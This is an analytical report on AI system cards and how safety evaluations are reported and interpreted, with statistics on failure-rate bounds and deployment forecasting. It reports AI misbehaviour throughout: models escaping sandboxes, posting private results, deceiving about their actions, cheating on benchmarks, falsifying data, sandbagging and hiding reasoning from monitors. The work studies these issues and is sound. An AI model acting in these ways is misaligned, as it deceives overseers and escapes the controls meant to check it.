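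The format of a test's questions can also hide differences between models. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which each question had a single correct choice, and both o3 and its older model o1 scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran a harder version that required the model to pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling and hidden real progress. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was not concealment. But a reader without specialist knowledge would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

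Safeguards affect scores in a similar way, because a refusal can look like inability. On the Astra card's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the model passed the threshold only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. If the card had given only the lower score and not mentioned refusals, readers could have concluded that the model was not capable enough to pass.

Scores are also hard to interpret without a human comparison. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on its chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether the improvement was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests, and its scores were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs on the other three. Reed and colleagues note that their comparison is flawed on the virology test,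 where the experts answered a harder version than Gemini did.

If a company does not say in advance what result would change its mind, it can explain away almost any score. The Astra card is better than the 2025 reports in this respect because it gives thresholds for its biology tests. Anthropic gave no such threshold for its ruling on Mythos 5.2's biological risk.

The hardest omission to detect is a test that the company ran but did not publish. A reader who sees one reassuring result cannot tell whether it was the only run or the best of five. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies that tested many variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their model with competitors' outdated scores. Those cases involved general ability, and the paper treats the same behaviour in safety testing as a future risk. STREAM therefore asks developers whether they registered their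 criteria before the test. Registration would give outsiders a list to check published results against, though it would not prevent selective publication.

### Taking one claim apart

OpenAI could have called Astra either better or worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols if the system card had reported only one of two test results. Astra scored 41.36 per cent on published protocols, below the threshold of 54, but 48.44 per cent on a similar test with unpublished protocols, above the threshold of 36.4. OpenAI took most such thresholds from strong experts.

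Before relying on such a claim, a reader needs to know:

- who the experts were, how many took part and how the developer recruited them. If 54 per cent was the agreed answer of a team, a model scoring 45 might still beat most of its members.
- whether the experts answered the same questions in the same format, and how much time and help they had.
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and how the developer counted refusals.
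- how many attempts, which tools and how much computing time the model had.
- how many questions there were. Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge for Opus 4 had 33, and on a test of that length a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.
- what else the developer ran to measure the same skill, and what score would have changed its decision.

An example question would also help. Anthropic described its 33 questions as covering biological weapons and steps towards making them. From that description, Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. If the model scored below expert level, that would be more reassuring on a test of planning than on a test of recall, because an expert can look up a forgotten fact.

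### Late and missing cards

In the spring of 2025, some safety reports did not appear at all, which was a bigger problem than missing details. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, published that May, describes reports that came months after the model or never. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had just missed its own deadline for a safety report. OpenAI staff had told the Financial Times that they lacked time to test models properly. British lawmakers later criticised Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune reported.

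OpenAI responded to critics with a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that it promised to update with test results after launch. More recently, it published its Astra card on launch day, and Google published a full safety report for Gemini 4 Argon as well as a short model card. xAI, which had earlier missed a deadline, published a model card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Mamirov and colleagues found that the card focused on refusals, resistance to attack and knowledge that could be used for good or harm. The card is an improvement for xAI, but one card does not show that it will document its models regularly.

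### Models in use before they have a card

A system card published on release day may come months after the model began to pose a risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) explains why. Testing before sale works well for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the customer, but an AI model can harm other people while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training.

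METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it. A company can withdraw a model from the public, but thieves can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test it before staff use it widely, monitor its use inside the company and protect whistleblowers. It also wants them to disclose how they decide to train larger models. METR objects only to relying on testing before release alone, and still considers such testing "likely a necessary measure".

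Events in July 2026 supported the argument. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* covers two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within a week, neither involving a version that the public could use. In one, models broke out of a closed test environment and into a Hugging Face database. In the other, an unreleased model posted its test results on the internet despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that this model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. Because OpenAI publishes its cards at release, outsiders had known about the model's mathematical ability for two months without a system card describing its behavior.

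Internal use can also be riskier than public use. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI acknowledges that risks rise when its staff give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's own infrastructure. The Astra card covered some of this through the simulation based on employees' coding tasks, but the public read about it only once the model was on sale.

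Some models never get a card. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Researchers want this sort of finding from system cards, but it came out in a newspaper. If companies write cards only for the models they release, the cards describe an unusually well-behaved sample of the models that exist.

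One response would be to stop making disclosure a condition of release. Staff rush to finish anything that could hold up a launch, so requiring more disclosures may produce worse ones. Tying disclosure to release may also encourage people to believe that a model is safe until the public can use it. A company could instead report every three months, or within a month of each release. Its regular reports could include any unreleased model that is much more capable than its public ones and that staff have used for longer than a set period. The delay would give the company time to decide what it could safely disclose, without revealing its next launch.

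There is still a good case for tying system cards to a model's release. Developers already write cards for launches, and customers need the information when they start using the product. Launches are public, so anyone can see when a card is late. Internal use often begins gradually, and outsiders cannot tell when a report on it is overdue. Requiring publication before internal use would increase the rush, and companies would resist describing models they had not announced.

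Quarterly reports also leave gaps, because staff may start using a new model just after a report is published. Until the next report, the public would have to judge the new model by an older model's results. That is reasonable if models improve gradually and the safeguards are somewhat stronger than they need to be. It becomes risky if progress speeds up, which is when people would most want to know what is happening inside the companies.

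It is probably sensible to have both a card for users at launch and a regular report covering every powerful model in use, released or not. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a step towards such a report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, applies to the models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model will get round human oversight.

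Cards can also go out of date after launch, as the later tests of dots showed. OpenAI added those results to the Astra card, but Mamirov and colleagues found that documentation usually stays the same when a model's abilities, training or safeguards change.

### Which omissions are justified

Developers give three main reasons for leaving things out, and each is sound for some details. The first is that publishing some details could be dangerous. A full set of questions and answers about making a pathogen could help someone make one, and OpenAI had a similar reason for not naming the browser that Astra attacked. But a criminal would gain almost nothing from knowing the number of questions, the experts' qualifications or whether the safeguards were on during the test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company leave the sensitive parts out of its report, show them to an independent body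 such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

The second reason is commercial secrecy. Mamirov and colleagues point out that detailed documentation can reveal a company's training methods, data sources and design choices to its rivals. This is a fair reason to withhold training methods, or the exact software that testers built around a model to improve its performance, but a poor one for withholding a test score or the number of attempts. Rivals can test a released model themselves, and they learn little from the number of people in the comparison group.

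Developers also worry that publishing a test will spoil it, because later models may learn the answers during training. OpenAI's doubts about Astra's ExploitBench score show that this is a real problem, which justifies keeping most of the questions private. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single example would preserve most of the benefit of secrecy, and the company could black out any dangerous part of it.

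None of these reasons justifies failing to say which result would have changed the decision. The company that trains the model already knows this threshold and is best placed to train the model to score just below it. Secrecy wouldn't prevent that, though a company might argue that publishing the threshold would encourage it. These reasons also don't justify leaving out tests altogether, because a company could list every test it ran and mark some results as confidential.

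Developers also leave information out because documenting it takes effort, though they are less likely to mention this reason. Good documentation takes staff away from other work and requires engineers, safety teams and publicists to cooperate. That may excuse a small company from running a large study with human experts, but reporting the number of questions in a completed test takes only a sentence.

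### Standards, redactions and safety cases

Reporting standards such as STREAM would remove many of the omissions that are easy to fix, but only if developers adopt them. A company could also meet every criterion and still have run a poor test. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people. Some of the most important evidence in 2026 came from that sort of work, such as the browser attack behind Astra's Critical ruling. A standard for those methods would be harder to write because the exercises vary more, but it would now be more useful.

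When developers keep information confidential, redacting it is better than omitting it silently, because readers can see that something is missing. Staufer and colleagues recommend redaction as a simple method with plenty of precedent. Its value depends largely on who decides what to remove. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo Research, which will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns from an employee and cannot establish independently, though it may tell readers if OpenAI refuses. Developers could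 follow similar rules in their own system cards by marking each removal and explaining its effect.

A safety case is more ambitious than a system card. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries where failures can kill people. A system card can present 30 tests without explaining how they support the release. In a safety case, the developer starts from the claim that the system is safe enough, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, which makes gaps easier to notice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases for decisions about developing and deploying models, including deployment inside the company.

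OpenAI took up the idea after its troubles in the summer of 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Companies would then make their safety argument months before publishing a system card. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems behave in new ways at each level of ability.

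According to Mowshowitz's summary, the guidelines call for evidence on alignment, containment and monitoring, and for written dissents. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve. Mowshowitz thought this would be far better than current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He also worried that arguments based on a list of risks are only as good as the list.

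By November, OpenAI said it had put its earlier aspirations into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI mentions holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of its caution, but that decision became public at about the same time as the September guidelines, so it is not evidence that the new process works.

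Apollo's assignment gives an idea of what such an argument looks like. Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for subverting the company's intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, since a clean record is weaker evidence if a model can hide its reasoning, as Astra increasingly can. A published safety case would have to state that dependence.

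## What does it prove when a model passes a test?

Even when a developer reports a test in full, readers can infer too much from the result. If a model breaks into a well-protected browser, it has shown that it can, and later failures do not change that. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used the wrong prompts or tools, or it may have held back. Only a lack of ability is reassuring, but the score is the same in all three cases.

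Alignment evaluations have the same asymmetry. One unauthorised login proves that a model will sometimes break the rules, but a run without one proves only that it followed them that time. Passing a safety test, whether by not completing a dangerous task or by behaving well, is therefore weaker evidence than failing one. Failures need checking too, because a model may have completed the task by remembering the answer or cheating.

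### Why a low score is a lower bound

In the Astra card, OpenAI describes its capability results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". It warns that better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more capability than its testers saw. Users can experiment with most of these for months after release, while testers often have little time. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of those days.

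Testers' best response is to remove the obstacles they already know about. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. Anthropic tested a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to find out how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. The variant did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. These methods deal with refusals, but they cannot show what a model could do with a technique not yet invented. A cautious developer therefore sets its threshold some way below the level of ability it considers dangerous.

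### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure. Its true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for the testers to have missed it by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest p that would still give a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

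(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. For 1,000 clean runs the bound is 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million comparable tasks. A model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would still complete 1,000 runs without a failure more than a third of the time. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs.

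The rule assumes that the runs are independent. If testers run 20 scenarios 50 times each, they have 1,000 runs, but the model may behave much the same way each time a scenario is repeated. In the worst case they have only 20 independent observations, and up to about 14 per cent of similar scenarios could cause a failure. Testers can reduce this problem by writing more scenarios instead of repeating the same ones, and by reporting both the number of scenarios and the number of runs.

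The runs must also be representative of the tasks the model will be given later. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified data labels. Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs with a prompt that explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, so the rule puts its failure rate with that prompt below 0.015 per cent. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent, which is more than ten times that bound.

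The graders must also recognise failures. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged none of Astra's actions as part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule gives an upper bound of about 55 such flags per million tasks. If the monitor detected only half of such misaligned actions, the upper bound on the actions would be about 110 per million tasks. Calculating the correct bound requires knowing how often the monitor misses these actions.

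In another test, OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and planted a honeypot, a trap offering a second way to obtain the answer through nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At its highest effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4 per cent of the time. Astra never did. OpenAI warns in the system card that Astra's zero comes from two planted services in unusually difficult challenges and provides limited evidence about other tasks. Its launch post gives the result as "0% of cases", against 48 per cent for Sol, without that warning beside it. The card's version is the better one to quote, because a customer could easily read the launch post's figure as a promise that Astra will never attack systems without permission.

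### One attempt and many attempts

As with the prompt injection tests of Astra, a single-attempt score is weak evidence of how well a model would resist a determined attacker, who can try again and adapt. In a comparison of results from Anthropic and OpenAI, VentureBeat reported on repeated attacks against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. In coding, attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred.

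The first figure is not enough to calculate the later ones. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 38 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred more than 99 per cent of the time. The measured rates are lower, probably because some targets resisted almost every attack while others were easy to break. Developers should therefore run the repeated attacks and publish the success rate at several numbers of attempts. Those rates would still depend on how inventive the attackers were.

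### Tests designed to tempt a model

Rare failures are easier to study in situations that make them more likely. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's models do routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside the sandbox, such as a password file, would help them finish. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that Anthropic built more than 1,700 scenarios from 26 sandboxes, each with a flaw chosen to be easy to find. Some tasks are impossible without leaving the sandbox. The prompts may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never give permission to leave.

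Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7 per cent and Mythos 5 in 25.8 per cent. Anthropic tested the models without the safeguards in its products and states that the rates are not estimates of how often this happens in real use.

Siren's results do not show that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than a model with no failures in 1,000 ordinary tasks. That model's failure rate in ordinary work could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, while Siren's rates apply only when a model faces a strong temptation and an easy way out. If one ordinary task in 10,000 presented such an opportunity, a misuse rate of 1.6 per cent would mean fewer than two cases in a million tasks, but if one in ten did, it would mean 1,600. Which figure is closer depends on how customers set up their agents, so it cannot be determined from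 Siren.

Siren is more useful for comparing models and testing remedies. Anthropic announced that recent models looked or tried to go outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). The rate fell to about 2 per cent or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. A customer can act on this finding without knowing the real failure rate. But because a few lines of instructions can change the result this much, a pass with careful instructions may not hold for a customer who leaves them out.

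### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The simplest way to measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, is to search the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of its samples from Astra, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same effort level. At Astra's highest effort level, the figure was 50.6 per cent.

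Anthropic's models have the same tendency. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four recent models voiced suspicion in 43 to 67 per cent of Siren's scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 per cent for the two older ones. The models that misused the bait least were also the most suspicious. According to Infobae, Anthropic credits part of the improvement to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this does not fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic cannot tell whether suspicion makes the models more cautious or whether training made them both more suspicious and more cautious.

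Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any suspicion it does not write down. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes an early attempt to get round this in 2025. Anthropic identified patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". When Anthropic suppressed these patterns and repeated the tests, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only some of its improvement.

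Anthropic did a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse, and had little effect on other tests. He agreed with Anthropic that awareness was not yet distorting the results much. This experiment is stronger evidence than a count of remarks, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But the suppression may also have disturbed other parts of the model's thinking, so awareness may not account for all of the change in behaviour.

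OpenAI looks for cases in which a model's suspicion that it is being tested appears to affect what it does. It calls any reasoning about how a model's work will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming", and calls it "oversight gaming" when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Astra's reasoning often considered whether the honeypot tasks were deliberately impossible, but this may not have affected its decision to leave the trap alone. Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built. The distinction is useful, but OpenAI relies on another language model to draw it from the written reasoning, and accepts that this does not prove the reasoning caused the behavior.

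### When suspicion makes little difference

Some evidence suggests that models behave similarly whether or not they believe a situation is real. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three companies' real systems during badly configured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later edited a transcript from one of these incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Given the edited transcript, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This is only one transcript, and the model may still have doubted that the situation was real, but the result counts against the idea that Claude breaks rules only when it thinks nothing is at stake.

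Suspecting that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which it could attack the suppliers of outside software. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet. It often considered that the environment might be fake and was sometimes right about the clues. If it attacked only because it had correctly identified a simulation, the result would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real life. But a model could also cause an accident by mistaking a real environment for a simulation. The institute points out that, in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

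According to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly raised a similar possibility for Claude, saying other Anthropic experiments suggested that it may respect limits better when it thinks a situation is real. If so, tests could overstate some kinds of misbehaviour. The effect of test awareness probably varies with the model and the temptation, so nobody can correct every score by the same amount.

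For now, the best way to handle models' suspicion that they are being tested is to make tests more realistic and compare runs with and without signs of that suspicion. In OpenAI's replayed conversations, Astra's advantage over Sol was about as large when neither model voiced suspicion. That makes it less likely that suspicion explains the whole improvement, although unspoken suspicion could still explain part of it.

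### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging would be a more serious problem, because a model that deliberately did badly on capability evaluations could convince its developer that it needed weaker safeguards. To find out whether this is possible, OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to underperform and checked whether automated monitors noticed. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When told to hide their underperformance, Astra did so much better than Sol, so OpenAI warned that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

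Transformer's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is “the world’s most intelligent and aligned model”* quotes this warning without the word "reliably", which makes it broader. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, told readers he was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging or sabotaging safety-related tasks it did not like. His worry deserves attention, but OpenAI's experiment does not show that this was happening, because the model had been instructed to underperform. The UK institute found no instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Apollo's welfare task is a reason not to dismiss the possibility, because Astra falsified labels there, though in only 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for Sol.

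OpenAI's experiment and Google's similar finding for Gemini 4 Argon do not establish a motive, but they make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence that a low score is genuine.

Testers can instead look for inconsistent scores. A model that hid a dangerous skill on one test would also need to hide it on related tests, or the low score would stand out. Further training on similar tasks may also bring out ability that a model was holding back, since the training rewards correct answers. Both methods work best with plenty of related results, so they are weakest for rare skills that only one or two tests measure, and those skills may matter most.

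### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. On one version of OpenAI's medical test, HealthBench Consensus, five recent models scored between 95.1 and 95.6. On the harder professional version, the same models scored between 51.8 and 64.7. Someone who saw only the first scores would have thought the models were almost equally good at medicine.

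Saturation is a particular problem for capability thresholds. A low score on a hard test can support a claim that a model is not yet dangerous, but a score near the top of an easy test cannot show how much more the model can do. OpenAI believes that two of its four tests for the High level in biology may be saturated and is considering retiring them. This makes little difference to Astra, which OpenAI already treats as High. But when a company says its model has not reached a threshold, a saturated test removes the main evidence for that claim.

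Anthropic has had this difficulty in judging how well its models can work independently. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that the company was "going on vibes". That is unfair if it implies that Anthropic had no other evidence, because the company had compared Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Their scores on a combined capability index were 162.1 and 161. But any error in the Fable 5 assessment would carry over to Opus 5.

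Developers can replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one. OpenAI is replacing two of its three older tests for the Critical level in biology with three new ones. But new tests take time to build, and models have been improving quickly enough to saturate some of them within a year or two. Developers can also measure effects on real work. Anthropic tracks whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research, a measure with no maximum score. Such measures are harder to reproduce and easier to dispute, but they remain informative after a model has answered nearly every question in a test.

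### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR measures a model's time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

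METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR considered three ways to count such attempts, and they gave very different results.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
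| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data from several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

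The first figure is the most useful to a customer who wants to know how much honest work to expect from Sol. It may understate the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. In the last figure, finding a hidden answer counts as doing the work. OpenAI faced a similar choice over refusals in biology, and there too, publishing the result under more than one rule was the most informative option. METR adds that its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating also depends partly on the test.

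Siren's results also depend on what Anthropic counts as a failure. Opus 5.5 and the other recent models failed in at least a fifth of scenarios by the broad measure, which counts looking outside the sandbox or trying to. They failed in fewer than one in 60 by the narrow measure, which counts misuse that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Anthropic emphasises the narrow measure, which is defensible because looking at a file does less harm than using a stolen password. But a hospital that wants its agents to stay away from patient records altogether would care more about the broad measure.

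After the main test failed, METR sensibly turned to other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion depends on OpenAI's figures and on the assumption that Sol had not broken sharply from the trend.

METR found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released about ten weeks later, had fewer visible faults and was better at hiding its reasoning. Results from action-only monitors suggest that some of the improvement is real. But METR argues that testing before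 release cannot establish whether a model has improved or become better at evading monitors, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

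## How well do tests before launch predict behaviour after it?

A developer can check whether its tests predict behaviour by forecasting before launch how often a model will misbehave, then measuring the rate afterwards. Most system cards don't allow this check because they give only scores on prompts that the developer chose for their difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives both a score of this kind and a forecast for the same behaviour. GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's rules on harassment 17.8 per cent of the time on difficult prompts taken from real conversations, but OpenAI expected it to break them in about 0.056 per cent of turns in ordinary conversations, roughly one three-hundredth as often.

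The first figure, 17.8 per cent, is not a prediction about daily use, so no later event could prove it wrong, not even a doubling of harassment in the month after launch. Some scores are even less relevant to the product. OpenAI reported the results of conversational tests in its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, but added that it did not believe they reflected real-world risk, since it would never offer the model as a general chatbot.

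Others can check a forecast only if it specifies the behaviour, the conversations it applies to, the period, and a way of counting that stays the same before and after launch. In June 2026, OpenAI published a study of such forecasts, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The study tested whether deployment simulation could forecast how often ChatGPT would misbehave. OpenAI later used the same method to compare Astra with Sol.

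### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the grading instructions for each one. A language model then grades the answers, and the share that fail is the forecast.
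5. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

If 20 of 200,000 regenerated answers contained harassment, for example, the forecast would be 10 cases per 100,000 turns. To measure how far a forecast r₁ is from the observed rate r₂, the researchers use

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

The error is the larger of the forecast and the outcome divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. Forecasting 10 when the outcome is 15 gives an error of 1.5, as does forecasting 15 when the outcome is 10. Ratios suit this problem because the rates differ so much. A miss of 5 per 100,000 turns is trivial for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 and serious for one that occurs twice. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the researchers estimate the rate from K cases in N answers as (K + ½)/(N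 + 1).

### The forecasts and their rivals

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool.

The researchers made their forecasts for the earlier models after the outcomes already existed, but the test on GPT-5.4 was stricter. They registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. They did not look at the outcomes, which came from conversations between 12 and 26 March, until 21 April. They therefore could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results, but the revised forecasts came too late to inform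 the decision to release the model.

The researchers compared the simulation with two other forecasts. The first assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The second used OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. For each kind of disallowed content, the researchers fitted a line, on a logarithmic scale, through three earlier models' test scores and real rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its test score. A good score could make this forecast far too low. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted only 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

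The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among the kinds of disallowed content that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. In the other four, all for GPT-5.4, the simulation was right every time and the difficult prompts were right twice.

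That comparison is less one-sided than the percentages suggest. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. The researchers also selected the 13 cases by how much the real rate changed, which nobody knows before launch. Across all 27 cases, the simulation predicted the right direction in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. A developer about to release a model would want to know how often the simulation gets the direction right when it forecasts a large change. A rough count from the study's published rates suggests about 10 times out of 12, which is still good, though all the large misses in direction came from GPT-5.2.

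The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs (20 behaviours for each of three models). This is strong evidence that the simulation can tell common failures from rare ones, but weaker evidence that its forecasts are accurate, because forecasts that were all exactly half the true rate would also correlate perfectly. The typical error is a better guide to accuracy. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, gives a median of 1.5 and says the worst errors can be about ten times larger.

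### No overall gain over assuming no change

The simulation did not forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous model's rates did, though the researchers had predicted it would. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, about what chance would give, and its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
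|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

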